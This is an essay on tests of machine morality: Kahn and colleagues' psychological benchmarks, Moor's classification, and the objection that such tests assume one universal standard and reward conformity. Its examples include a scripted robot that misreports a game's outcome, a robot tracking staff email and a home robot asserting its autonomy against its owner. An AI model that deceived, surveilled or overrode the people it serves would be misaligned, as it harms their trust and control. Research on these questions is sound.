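# Do Tests of Machine Morality Assume One Universal Standard, and Do They Measure Conformity Rather Than Personhood?

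## What is being evaluated, and the terms needed

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could act or reason morally, and of how to tell whether they do. Computer ethics, by contrast, concerns how people use computers. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argued that the field matters because machines' actions already have ethical consequences. Their example was South Korea, which had brought together more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010. Researchers have proposed several criteria for judging whether a machine acts or reasons morally, including reciprocity, privacy, moral accountability and intrinsic moral value. Critics object that these criteria assume everyone shares one morality, and that a machine can meet them without being a person.

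A care robot in a patient's home is an example of what can be evaluated. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) described such a case to 21 focus groups in the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands, with 123 participants who were older people, paid carers, or relatives and friends who gave unpaid care. Louis, who is 75, has a robot that helps him monitor his blood pressure. He falls regularly, usually gets up by himself, and does not let the robot alert his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to give him extra care. The family want to reprogram the robot to report his falls.

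An observer could ask about the robot's conduct, meaning whether it acts rightly when it sends no alert. An observer could also ask about its capacities, such as whether it understands what a confidence is or weighs anything before it stays silent. A third question is about its status, meaning whether the robot is someone, to whom Louis might owe something in return. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

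### Conduct, capacity and status

The focus groups argued about conduct. One participant pointed out that the family brought Louis food, did his laundry and took turns to sit with him when he was ill, and saw "a bit of a quid pro quo" in letting them know about his falls. In several groups, participants thought that Louis's sons should have a say in his affairs but his daughters-in-law should not, even though the daughters-in-law were also caring for him. Jenkins and Draper argue that whether the robot should share what it observes depends partly on its role. A robot that is an extension of the healthcare team may legitimately do so, but a companion robot may lose the trust that makes it useful. The groups came largely from existing user panels, so they show the range of opinions better than how common each one is.

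*What should a robot disclose about me?*, a study by Honda's research institutes in Germany and Japan, also found that judgements depend on circumstances. Participants read short descriptions of a home robot that could get its owner help by revealing something about him to family, to friends or to someone he hardly knew, and they chose the most appropriate level of disclosure. Their choices depended on the kind of information and the relationship, and seemed to depend on the expected benefit and the participant's general attitude to privacy too. Even judging conduct therefore requires a standard, and the people who might live with these robots do not all use the same one.

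Capacity is harder to observe because different processes can produce the same behavior. Louis's robot may send no alert because somebody switched the alert off, or because its program compared his wishes with the danger of another fall and gave his wishes priority.

Philosophers discuss capacity mainly as a question of moral agency. A moral agent is a being that can do wrong and be held responsible for it. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds three features in the usual definitions: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is responsible and accountable for what it does. On this conception, only rational adult humans qualify. Brey adds that accountability, unlike responsibility in general, presupposes shared community standards that people can appeal to when they praise or blame.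 Anyone who uses moral accountability as a criterion for robots must therefore apply it by some community's standards.

An artificial moral agent is a robot or program that can act on moral considerations, or at least avoid immoral behaviour. Some authors Brey discusses extend moral agency to artifacts in general, including speed bumps, because they enforce a rule about safe driving. Others extend it only to machines capable of autonomous behaviour and intelligent information processing. Brey would call artifacts "moral factors", things that affect moral outcomes without being agents. He expects that even advanced robots capable of moral deliberation will lack some of what full agency needs.

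A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most moral agents are also patients, but a newborn baby is a patient without being an agent, because people can wrong it although it cannot do wrong itself. Moral status therefore does not depend solely on the capacities of an agent. Here, a person is a being with high moral standing, which accounts of personhood ground in capacities, relationships or recognition by a community. Jecker et al. note that philosophers ordinarily take personhood to carry a stringent presumption against interfering with the person, sometimes a strong reason to aid them, and less often a strong reason to treat them fairly. A being that is not a full person can still have moral worth for its own sake.

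The question of status is older than machine ethics. *Social Robots and Society* traces the word "robot" to the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labour", and to a 1920 play in which factory robots come to want their freedom. Today the question arises mostly with social robots, which have physical bodies and interact with people through social means such as speech and gesture. Some look human and others look like animals, such as Paro, a robotic seal meant to calm care home residents. In 2017 Saudi Arabia made the humanlike robot Sophia an "honorary citizen", but this was not evidence of Sophia's capacities.

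### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The best-known classification of machines by moral capacity is that of the philosopher James Moor. In a version from 2009, Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following, and allows that one machine may belong to several kinds:

- Ethical-impact agents have actions with ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
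- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically of safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine checks that the funds are there and pays out the right amount.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor's example comes from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
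- Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements across many situations, and in addition have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. A normal adult human being is the standard example.

Moor distinguishes acting according to ethics from acting from it. An implicit agent only does what ethics would require, whereas an explicit agent uses ethical principles to decide what to do. The robot with its alert switched off is at most an implicit agent. It would be an explicit agent if it could weigh Louis's privacy against his safety and make similar judgments sensibly in cases its makers had not foreseen.

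Moor also proposed using evidence to judge a robot's competence, one area of decision at a time. Evaluators could compare its decisions with those of humans or ask it to justify them. He thought justification was the more credible test because humans often disagree about ethics, so there is no single set of human decisions to compare with. That test still depends partly on human standards, since somebody must find the justifications persuasive. Moor also distinguished between whether a robot is competent to make a decision and whether it should be allowed to. Even if a robot were perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, she would still have good reason to choose it herself.

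Moor thinks a machine without consciousness could pass such tests. A chess program plays well without being conscious because it has the information it needs and processes it properly, and he sees no reason why ethical decisions should be different. This analogy supports conclusions about a machine's conduct more than about its status, since nobody thinks winning at chess entitles a program to anything. Moor does not suggest otherwise. He reserves the word "persons" for full ethical agents and recommends that the field pursue the lower goal of building explicit ethical agents.

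Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, which would make the first three kinds in Moor's classification tools. The roboticist Alan Winfield accepts the classification but warns against treating its steps as equal. He considers the step from ethical-impact to implicit agents small, the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full ethical agents a "huge gulf". If he is right, progress through the lower kinds is poor evidence that a machine is close to being a person.

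### Realism, relativism, universalism and pluralism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. A realist who believes the robot ought to have reported Louis's fall believes this would be true even if every family and nurse approved of its silence.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a culture or some other framework. A relativist can say that the robot should have told the family by one society's norms and should not have by another's, and that no further fact makes either society mistaken. Relativism goes beyond the observation that moral codes vary, which a realist can accept while concluding that some of the codes are wrong.

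Moral universalism is the view that some moral standard applies to everyone in a similar situation, whatever their culture, sex or religion. It differs from moral realism, which is a view about what makes moral claims true, and a philosopher can hold one without the other. R. M. Hare, for instance, thought moral judgements were prescriptions rather than reports of fact, but held that anyone who makes one is committed to making the same judgement in every relevantly similar case.

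Ethical pluralism is the view that more than one moral outlook can be legitimate, though not every outlook is. A pluralist might accept both a household in which old people keep their falls to themselves and one in which relatives expect to be told, but still condemn a family that uses the robot to bully Louis.

Critics of universal standards sometimes attack views that a universalist need not hold. One is absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the circumstances. Utilitarians, for example, apply the same test to everybody by judging acts by their effect on overall well-being. By that test, the robot should report a fall that leaves Louis helpless on the floor, but perhaps keep quiet about a harmless stumble. A universalist also need not believe in a single value. Isaiah Berlin thought that human beings recognise many ultimate values, that these can conflict, and that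 no common measure ranks them. Someone who agrees with him can still hold that privacy and safety both matter in every society. So the fact that people want different disclosures in different circumstances counts against a rigid rule, but not by itself against a universal standard.

### The criteria and the objection to them

Proposals for evaluating machines fall into a few families. One uses psychological benchmarks, which are categories of interaction basic to human life that researchers can use to measure their success in building humanlike robots. *What is a human?* (Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2007) introduces the term and provisionally lists nine. In tests with human judges, such as the moral Turing test, people judge a machine's answers or conduct by comparing them with a person's. Scored datasets are collections of moral questions or situations with recorded answers, and a machine's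 score reflects how often its answers match them. Lists of capacities state what a being must be able to do to count as a person. For example, Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, would grant a legal right to personhood to an artifact that can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication, has a sense of being a self with a plan for its life, and can live in a community with other persons based on at least mutual self-interest.

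These families assess different things, so a criticism that is fair to one may not apply to another. A scored dataset samples conduct only in the form of answers. Hubbard starts from capacities and draws a conclusion about legal status. Kahn and colleagues distinguish what a humanlike robot is from what people take it to be, and they designed their benchmarks to study the latter.

Critics make two objections to the criteria. The first is that the criteria assume moral universals, so people who use them judge machines everywhere by one society's idea of, for example, privacy or fair exchange. The second is that a machine that passes has shown conformity, not personhood. Conformity here means that a machine's outputs or behaviour agree with a norm or with human judgements, whatever produces the agreement. Just as a locked filing cabinet conforms to a norm of confidentiality, so does a robot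 whose alert somebody has switched off.

Both charges can draw on an account like the one in *Long-term relationships as a benchmark for robot personhood* (MacDorman and Cowley, 2006). MacDorman and Cowley describe the human body as making itself into a person by becoming attuned, within social relationships, to the emotional consequences of its actions. In their account, norms develop during this process and provide the standards for judging conduct. They ask whether a robot's body could develop in the same way. If standards develop within relationships, a single list for all robots may suit some relationships badly. A short test may also fail to measure personhood if that too develops within relationships.

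Either part of the objection could still be true without the other. If every carer in the world really is bound to keep a patient's confidences, the charge about universals fails for this criterion, but the robot with the disconnected alert still meets it perfectly and is still not a person. The norm might instead be only a local custom of Dutch home nursing. A robot might understand that custom, be able to explain it and argue against it, and keep to it out of concern for Louis. It would then pass for reasons that bear on whether it is a person.

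The two charges also imply different mistakes. A test with a parochial standard will fail some who ought to pass, including people from other societies whose personhood nobody doubts, while a test of mere conformity will pass machines that have nothing behind their behaviour. Surveys across cultures can help detect a parochial standard, but detecting empty conformity takes evidence about how a machine comes to act as it does. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. Adding the norms of twenty more societies makes a test less parochial, but a machine with twenty more scripts can pass it. If designers examine the machine's reasons instead, they may learn why it kept Louis's secret, but they can still judge those reasons by one society's standards.

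The objection that these tests measure conformity applies only to claims about a machine's capacity or status. Louis's family want a device that reliably reports a fall, and conformity is enough for that.

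## The psychological benchmarks for humanlike robots

In 2007, Kahn and colleagues proposed a list of psychological benchmarks for humanlike robots that included reciprocity, privacy, moral accountability and intrinsic moral value. They took the word "benchmark" from computer science, where developers can test a new database system by running standard queries on a standard dataset and comparing the result with other systems' results. People who built humanlike robots had no comparable way to tell how well they were doing.

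The proposal does not assume that every robot should resemble a person. A human shape serves no purpose in assembly-line robots, and an older person may not want a robot with a humanlike face helping them to the bathroom. But people may find it easier to communicate with a robot that behaves as they do than to adapt to a computer, and some might benefit from a robot's company.

Kahn and colleagues wanted to measure success with benchmarks more general than any single psychological finding. They decided against repeating established studies with a robot in place of one of the people, because psychologists had published at least tens of thousands of findings in 50 years and nobody had a principled way to choose among them. Robots might also bring about forms of interaction that psychologists had never studied. A benchmark must capture something basic to human life and be more abstract than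 a psychological instrument, such as a rating scale, but researchers must still be able to derive testable claims from it. For example, reciprocity is a benchmark, and a questionnaire about taking turns would be only one way of testing it. Kahn and colleagues guessed that the field might need 25 to 35 benchmarks, and suggested emotion, attachment and memory as further candidates.

### What a robot is and what people take it to be

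An ontological claim about a robot concerns what the robot is. Kahn and colleagues consider a future robot that is virtually humanlike. The strong ontological claim is that such a robot has actually become human. The weak one is that it only appears human and remains an artifact, which might process symbols without understanding them. A psychological claim concerns what people take the robot to be. The strong psychological claim is that people would think of it as human, and the weak one is that they would think of it as a machine, or at least not as a human. Either ontological claim can be true together with either psychological claim, which gives four combinations:

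| | People believe it is human | People do not believe it is human |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot has become human** | People are right | People fail to recognise a human |
| **The robot cannot become human** | People mistake an artifact for a human | People are right |

The two kinds of mistake would have different victims. People who failed to recognise a human might sell or scrap someone with a claim to their protection. People who mistook an artifact for a human might make sacrifices for it, or blame it for something its makers did. The benchmarks help researchers find out what people believe about a robot, which is the difference between the columns, but not which row the robot belongs in.

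Kahn and colleagues thought the psychological question was at least as important as the ontological one for the functioning and wellbeing of society. Members of the same group had already separated the two questions in *Social and moral relationships with robotic others* (Kahn, Freier and colleagues, 2004). They argued that people often have quick and powerful social responses to robots, but that the relationship is psychologically impoverished, perhaps fundamentally, and especially from a moral perspective.

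### The nine benchmarks

Kahn and colleagues allowed that some of the nine might have to go.

| Benchmark | What researchers would try to find out |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether people come to think of a humanlike robot as autonomous |
| Imitation | How well robots imitate people, whether people see this as active or passive copying, and whether people imitate robots |
| Intrinsic moral value | Whether people value a robot for its own sake |
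| Moral accountability | Whether people hold the robot itself responsible and blameworthy |
| Privacy | Whether a robot can by itself intrude on people's privacy |
| Reciprocity | Whether people can have a substantive reciprocal relationship with a robot |
| Conventionality | Whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention when a robot is involved, as they do among humans |
| Creativity | Whether people treat a robot as a partner in creative work |
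| Authenticity of relation | Whether a person can relate to a robot as a "You" and not only as an "It" |

The last benchmark uses the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between I-You relationships, in which a person meets another with their whole being, and I-It relationships, in which they treat the other as something to analyse and use.

Autonomy here partly means independence from other people's influence, although an autonomous person still takes others into account. Kahn and colleagues imagine a home robot that has read its owner's email and tells him that phoning his mother should be his first priority that evening. When he replies that this is none of its business, the robot answers that it is the autonomous robot he bought. The benchmark concerns whether he accepts that claim. Kahn and colleagues admit they gave no clear directions for assessing autonomy. Any assessment would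 also need a comparison with how much autonomy people attribute to themselves and one another.

### Intrinsic moral value

A being has intrinsic moral value if it matters for its own sake. The benchmark is whether people will think humanoid robots have this value. Asking them directly does not settle the question. Someone who says it would be wrong to hit a humanoid with a baseball bat may be thinking of the owner's anger, the price of the robot, or the effect of the violence on the person swinging the bat, none of which implies that the robot matters in itself.

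To exclude such reasons, Kahn and colleagues adapted a method from a study of children's attitudes to nature. In that study, aliens come to an earth without people and harm its animals and trees, and the interviewer asks whether this is all right. Children said nature had intrinsic value significantly more often in this scenario than when answering comparison questions. In the robot version, the interviewer asks whether the aliens may shut a humanoid in a closet for a few years, make it their servant, buy and sell it, or crush it like a used car. Because the scenario has no people in it, a child who objects cannot be worried about a human owner.

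Kahn and colleagues point out that robots that survive on an earth without people are fully autonomous, so the answers may have little bearing on robots that people make and run. A child may also object to the cruelty because it is bad for the aliens who practise it, a reason unrelated to the robot's value.

They also suggested setting a robot's moral claim against a person's interests. In their example, a man named Daniel has grown attached to his humanoid and believes it is attached to him. After a burglary, it tells him that it is frightened and asks him to stay home with it every evening for two weeks. Researchers would compare how willing people are to do this for the robot and for a human housemate. This test is more demanding than the alien scenario because the person has to give something up.

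The early evidence came from AIBO, Sony's robotic dog. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings from online AIBO forums. After a television programme showed an AIBO being thrown in the garbage, one member compared this to burying a bag of puppies. Such reactions were unusual. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports that 75% of forum members affirmed that AIBO was a technology, 60% that it had mental states and 59% that it was a social being, but only 12% of postings affirmed that it had moral standing.

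These people were presumably fond enough of AIBO to discuss it online, so one might have expected a larger share. The category was also very broad. A posting counted if it implied that AIBO had rights, deserved care, or could be morally responsible, so the category combined criteria for being a moral patient with criteria for being a moral agent.

In another study, by contrast, 76% of children granted moral standing to AIBO, not far below the 86% who granted it to a living dog. Kahn and colleagues thought the questions might partly explain the inconsistent results. Two of the five moral questions were whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage and whether it would be OK to destroy it. A child might say no to both about an expensive computer, simply because doing either would be wasteful.

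The researchers designed the closet study to ask more precise questions. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot developed in Japan. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A second experimenter then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

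In the 50-minute interview that followed, researchers counted a child's judgement as moral only if the child said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would also be wrong in a country where people usually did so, and that the reason was justice, fairness or harm. For comparison, the interviewers asked the same questions about a person and about a broom. They also asked whether people could buy and sell Robovie, whether it should vote or receive pay, and what aliens could do to robots like it.

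Most children believed that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings. They thought people should treat it fairly and not harm it psychologically. But they also thought people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or be paid for its work. More than half of the 15-year-olds saw it as a mental, social and partly moral being, though to a lesser degree than the younger children did.

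The children gave Robovie some of the protection they would give a person, but accepted that somebody could own it. This is evidence that they thought it had moral value, but hardly evidence that they considered it a person. The researchers had also written Robovie's protest, which appealed directly to fairness and fear. The children might have been less sympathetic to a robot that went into the closet silently.

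### Moral accountability

Holding someone morally accountable means regarding them as open to blame. Kahn and colleagues distinguish blame from punishment, which can continue even if nobody could have acted otherwise. They compare a criminal who kills a walker in the woods with a mountain lion that does the same. People may hunt down the lion to protect other walkers, but most would not hold it morally accountable.

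The benchmark is whether people will come to believe that humanoid robots are accountable for the behaviour they cause. Kahn and colleagues propose studying unfairness, such as a robot in a daycare centre giving more treats to some children than to others, and direct harm to people's physical, material or psychological welfare. In both cases, researchers would ask whether people blame the robot itself.

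Kahn and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which Friedman and Millett interviewed undergraduates majoring in computer science. In one scenario, a computer error caused a medical system to give a cancer patient too much radiation. Of the students, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for such errors, even though they knew something about how computers work and the systems did little that resembled human behaviour. Kahn and colleagues conclude that such judgements will matter more as machines take on humanlike forms.

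In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues tested this question with a robot called Robovie. They published the script and interview questions in *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013). The harm was the loss of a $20 prize. Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, which introduced itself, talked about bonsai trees and complimented them on their shoes. Each student then had two minutes to find at least seven items in the room and win the prize. The game was easy enough that everyone could find more than seven, but Robovie told each student that they had found only five and had not won. No experimenter was in the room to correct it.

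University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that some participants accused Robovie of lying or cheating. In a 50-minute interview afterwards, the students rated how accountable Robovie was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). They also rated a human who had done the same thing and a vending machine that failed to give change. 65% attributed some level of moral accountability to Robovie. They held it less accountable than a human but more than a vending machine.

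Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that roughly three in four students believed Robovie was capable of thought and friendship, and said they could forgive it for a wrong. Half considered it conscious, and only about 30% believed it had emotions. Since 65% held it accountable to some degree, some of them must have blamed a robot they did not consider conscious. Moor's full ethical agents must be conscious, so ordinary judgements of accountability do not necessarily follow philosophers' conditions.

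The 65% covers every degree of accountability, including slight ones, and forty undergraduates are a small and narrow sample. The script may also have affected the result. When students objected, Robovie could reply that it never made mistakes like that and that it was responsible for judging whether they had won. Some participants therefore heard the robot claim responsibility shortly before an interviewer asked them how responsible it was. The comparison with the vending machine has a similar weakness, because only the robot had argued with them.

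### Privacy

Kahn and colleagues describe privacy as a claim, entitlement, right or ability to determine what others can learn about oneself and to withdraw from society. They argue that people need some privacy to develop a healthy sense of identity and to form attachments based on trust.

Louis's family were concerned with what his robot should tell them, but its watching and recording may already intrude on him. Kahn and colleagues imagine a robot that moves around a research laboratory and makes friends with the staff. It tells Fred it noticed he left early yesterday and asks whether he is feeling okay. It also keeps track of the staff's email and shares what it learns with other robots. If it reported to Fred's boss, it would be partly a surveillance system. The benchmark is whether the robot can encroach on Fred's privacy even if no human ever receives the information.

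They compare this to Gmail, which at that time scanned messages for advertisers' keywords without any person reading the messages. It was still unclear whether users felt that this compromised their privacy. A robot might make the feeling stronger because it has a body and speaks to people about what it has seen. Someone who feels that a robot is spying on them also attributes more to it than to a filing cabinet that holds the same information.

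Privacy is less developed than the other benchmarks discussed here, because Kahn and colleagues proposed no specific experiment for it. The closet study provides some indirect evidence. Most of the children thought of Robovie as a social being they could trust with secrets. But researchers were controlling the robot remotely and might have learned any secret a child told it, so the children's trust doesn't show that Robovie was trustworthy.

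### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the benchmark closest to cooperation. Its most familiar moral form is the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Many psychologists who study moral development consider reciprocal relationships essential to it, because children learn through them to take another person's perspective and to look for solutions that serve competing interests. Kahn and colleagues argue that a child whose main relationships were with slaves would have difficulty developing morally, since the child would rarely need to adjust his or her own desires.

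The criterion question is whether people can have substantive reciprocal relationships with humanoids. Shaking a robot's hand or playing air hockey with it is reciprocal in a limited way. The harder question is whether the relationship can have the same form as one between people, or whether the human can always control or ignore the robot without moral consequences.

An imagined card game shows what more would be needed. Sam, who is seven, wants to play five card draw, while a robot called Jessie prefers seven card draw and suggests taking turns. Sam insists on his own way, and Jessie tells him he can just go home. Sam reconsiders and proposes a different game that they both like. He has to consider what Jessie wants because Jessie, unlike a perfectly obedient robot, does not give in.

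The experimental evidence concerns simpler exchanges. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, in *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, observed 80 children, half aged 34 to 50 months and half 58 to 74 months. Each child played with AIBO and a stuffed dog of roughly the same size while answering questions in a session of about 45 minutes. The researchers recorded an attempt at reciprocity when a child responded to the toy and expected it to respond in kind. For example, one child saw AIBO looking for a ball, put the ball in front of it and told it to kick.

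They counted 683 such attempts with AIBO and 180 with the stuffed dog. Other behaviour differed too:

| Behaviour | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at reciprocity | 683 | 180 |
| Affection | 294 | 310 |
| Apprehension, such as flinching | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreatment, such as throwing | 39 | 184 |
| Moving the toy or making sounds for it | 20 | 207 |

The children's interview answers showed no such contrast. Averaged over the questions, 63% attributed moral standing to AIBO and 67% to the stuffed dog, and 66% attributed mental states to AIBO and 64% to the stuffed dog. Perhaps the children were pretending with both. Kahn and colleagues doubted that pretence could fully explain how the children treated AIBO, because those who flinched from it seemed to believe it might be a threat.

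The large difference in attempts at reciprocity is weaker evidence of a moral relationship than it might seem. AIBO could move and kick a ball, so a child had good reason to expect a response. Telling it to kick is closer to giving an order than to working out a fair arrangement, which Sam had to do. The researchers expected children's moral relationships with robotic pets to be impoverished. They compared caring about such a pet to caring about an old car and crying when someone tows it to the junkyard.

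### Attribution, obedience and status

Most of the nine benchmarks measure what people attribute to a robot, or how they behave towards it as a result. Imitation is a partial exception, because one version measures how well the robot copies people. The other benchmarks do not test whether the robot follows a norm. Students held Robovie accountable because it scored their game unfairly, and they would have had nothing to blame it for if it had followed the rules. Similarly, the laboratory robot is relevant to the privacy benchmark because it may intrude on Fred, and Jessie gives Sam a chance at real reciprocity by refusing to do as he says.

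Obeying norms is therefore not enough for a robot to pass most of these benchmarks, though conformity can still affect the results indirectly. Robovie shook hands, made small talk and apologised for a joke, and these familiar manners may have encouraged people to attribute a mind to it. If so, the robot's conformity would help explain the attribution, but the benchmark would still be measuring the attribution.

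People's attributions also do not prove what a robot is. In the accountability experiment, the students who blamed Robovie were responding to conduct that humans had planned. Someone at a computer in a nearby office was controlling the robot, and the researchers had scripted most of what it said. Similarly, preschool children accorded moral standing to the stuffed dog about as often as to AIBO. Kahn and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they deny that their benchmarks are minimal requirements of personhood. People's attributions would be more directly relevant if personhood depends on recognition by a community, but a few dozen interviews would not amount to such recognition.

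Even mistaken attributions can have practical consequences. The philosopher Markus Kneer notes that philosophers consider it absurd to blame robots, but that several studies have found that people do blame them in certain contexts. He worries that this could shift blame away from the owners, users or designers who ought to answer for the harm. People may blame robots because they are willing to ascribe guilty states of mind to them, a possibility Kneer investigated in an experiment with 513 participants. If blame does shift in this way, a high score for moral accountability might be a warning to regulators rather than a success for the robot's builders.

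*Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* examined what leads people to give artificial beings moral consideration. Its 1,163 participants judged 30,238 profiles of artificial entities that varied at random on 11 features, which let researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. All 11 affected how wrong participants thought it was to harm the entity. This supports the idea that people's moral concern for machines is a matter of degree and depends on several characteristics. However, the participants were judging descriptions and might respond differently to a robot in front of them.

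The AIBO and Robovie figures show how particular groups responded to the robots of their time. Robovie needed a hidden operator to converse about bonsai trees, while chatbots now converse without one. Their fluency might lead people to attribute more to them than the students attributed to Robovie, but greater familiarity with chatbots might have the opposite effect. The 65% who held Robovie accountable is therefore not an estimate of how many people would blame a chatbot today.

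## The objection that the benchmarks assume moral universals

In 2006, a year before the list of nine benchmarks appeared, MacDorman and Cowley proposed judging robots by whether they can sustain long-term relationships. In the abstract of their conference paper, they contrast this test with earlier benchmarks, most of which they say rest on definitions of personhood that are "trivial, subjective, or based on assumptions about moral universals".

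The "or" matters because a definition could have one of these faults without the others. MacDorman and Cowley do not identify the researchers they mean in their abstract. Kahn and colleagues presented an early version of their benchmarks at the same conference. It included six of the later nine: autonomy, imitation, intrinsic moral value, moral accountability, privacy and reciprocity. It would be odd to call a paper from the same conference previous research, so the criticism may have been aimed at other work, though it could still be true of the benchmarks.

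Two of the three faults are easy to assess. Most of the benchmarks are subjective in that they measure people's opinions of a robot, but Kahn and colleagues chose to study opinions and do not treat them as proof of what a robot is. A test that a robot could pass by shaking hands would be trivial, and they exclude such tests by asking for a substantive reciprocal relationship. The charge that the benchmarks assume moral universals needs more care. MacDorman and Cowley do not make the separate charge about conformity in their abstract.

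### From a body to a person

MacDorman and Cowley begin with human development. A toddler who snatches a toy and gets upset when this makes another child cry is becoming attuned to the emotional consequences of the act. Norms develop out of such experiences and shape what the child notices and does. The child also comes to act as a character in "the drama of life" and forms a unique identity and perspective out of beliefs, intentions and experiences.

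Relationships come before norms in this account. A programmer who gives a robot a list of norms on its first day reverses that order, so the robot has norms without the experiences from which people get them. A test that starts from a fixed list of norms has a similar gap, because it does not measure how the robot acquired them.

MacDorman and Cowley argue that to become a person in the same way, a robot must be able to build an identity for itself, take on various roles, and be selective about whom it befriends. Louis's care robot would need to be more than what its last user wanted. It might be a nurse's assistant in the morning and Louis's opponent at cards in the evening, and it would have to prefer some people's company to others'. Each of these abilities could be a benchmark of personhood, but MacDorman and Cowley find the ability to sustain long-term relationships the most compelling.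 Such relationships require a robot to recreate itself continually as it "scripts its own future". A robot that suited Louis at 75 would have to become a different sort of companion when he was 85 and could no longer follow the card game.

Jones (2017), in *What makes a robot ‘social’?*, quotes researchers who want to create an artificial person and do not want to restrict personhood to one species. They define "person" in language "free of speciesism", by which they mean the presumption of human superiority. They also say that the most humanlike robots are best equipped for reciprocal relationships with human beings. That gives humanlike robots an advantage in the test that may have nothing to do with personhood. A robot with an alien body and odd interests might have excellent long-term relationships with other robots and none with people.

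The abstract does not specify what a robot would have to do to keep a friend. Clocksin (2023), in *Guidelines for Computational Modeling of Friendship*, takes up the benchmark and tries to work this out for a computer simulation. His artificial agents form friendships around "social objects", such as a football team, a shared meal or a ritual. Each agent has values, attitudes and four quantities called energy, stress, reward and attach, which are loosely analogous to adrenaline, cortisol, endorphin and oxytocin. Events change these quantities, which influence what the agent does next.

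This is a rough counterpart to the toddler's distress at the other child's crying. Clocksin says that he is not modelling human hormones. A critic of such simulations would dispute that anything matters to an agent because a number labelled "stress" has gone up, and running the simulation for longer would not settle the dispute.

### The objection step by step

Neither charge has a canonical formulation. A fair reconstruction is:

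1. To apply a criterion such as privacy, an evaluator needs a standard for what counts as meeting it.
2. Societies differ over what that standard should be.
3. The evaluator uses one society's standard and takes the result to hold everywhere.
4. Therefore, the evaluator assumes that one moral standard is valid for everyone.
5. A robot meets the criterion if its behaviour agrees with the standard.
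6. A robot's behaviour can agree with a standard although nothing about the robot makes it a person.
7. Therefore, a robot that meets the criterion has shown conformity and not personhood.

The objection needs the disagreement between societies only to show that assuming a universal standard does harm, not to show that the evaluator assumes one. Nobody would complain about a standard that everyone already shared. Few people would deny that something can behave as a standard requires without being a person, as a locked filing cabinet does when it keeps secrets. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends mostly on whether evaluators do apply one society's standard to others, and on whether a robot does pass by behaving as the standard requires.

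### Do the benchmarks export one standard?

Kahn and colleagues say research shows that privacy exists across cultures "in some form", which is compatible with very different rules about who may know what. Researchers who use the benchmark don't have to choose among these rules to decide what counts as an intrusion. They can ask Fred whether the laboratory robot has intruded on his privacy, and he will answer by his own standard. The objection is stronger against the definition of privacy, which concerns an individual's control over the information that reaches others. Someone who thinks an old man's falls are his family's business may not accept that he alone should decide who hears about them.

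On accountability, Kahn and colleagues make a bolder generalisation, that holding people of sound mind accountable for their actions is a defining feature of the moral life, and likely of all legal systems. Even if this is true everywhere, people blame someone only for what they consider wrong. Anyone who thinks children should have equal shares will consider the daycare robot unfair for giving some children more treats. A participant who thinks the youngest should get more might see nothing to blame, and a researcher could mistake this for a belief that robots are not accountable. It helps to ask about a human who did the same thing, as the researchers did in the experiment with the lost $20 prize. If the participant does not blame the human either, the disagreement is about how the treats should be shared.

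The critics have a better case against reciprocity. Kahn and colleagues draw on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who distinguished heteronomous relationships, in which one side respects authority, rules and the social order, from autonomous ones, based on equality and mutual respect. Children develop autonomous relationships in middle childhood, largely through dealing with peers. Lawrence Kohlberg similarly placed obedience to social systems in the middle stages of moral development and autonomous moral thinking in the last stages, which some people never reach. Both theories rank relationships between equals above relationships of deference.

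Sam and the robot Jessie settle their quarrel over card games as equals. In a household where children owe their elders obedience and elders owe them protection and teaching, each side gives something, but they do not take turns deciding. If Jessie had the role of a grandparent there, Sam's family might think he should have played the game Jessie wanted. An evaluator who counted only bargaining between equals as reciprocity would be imposing one society's standard on another. The benchmark does not require this, because it concerns whether people deal with a robot in the same way they deal with one another, and researchers could make that comparison within Sam's own society.

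For intrinsic moral value, the assumption of universality comes from the interview method. Researchers who interview children about robots must separate moral judgements from judgements about convention, and Kahn and colleagues do this with a method from the psychologist Elliot Turiel. Children in the United States typically say that pupils may not call teachers by their first names, but they change their answer if the principal allows it, or if the school is in another country where the principal allows it. They also say that a bully may not start a fight with a younger child, and they don't change this answer even if the principal allows it, in either country. Kahn and colleagues report that more than 100 studies have found that people make this distinction.

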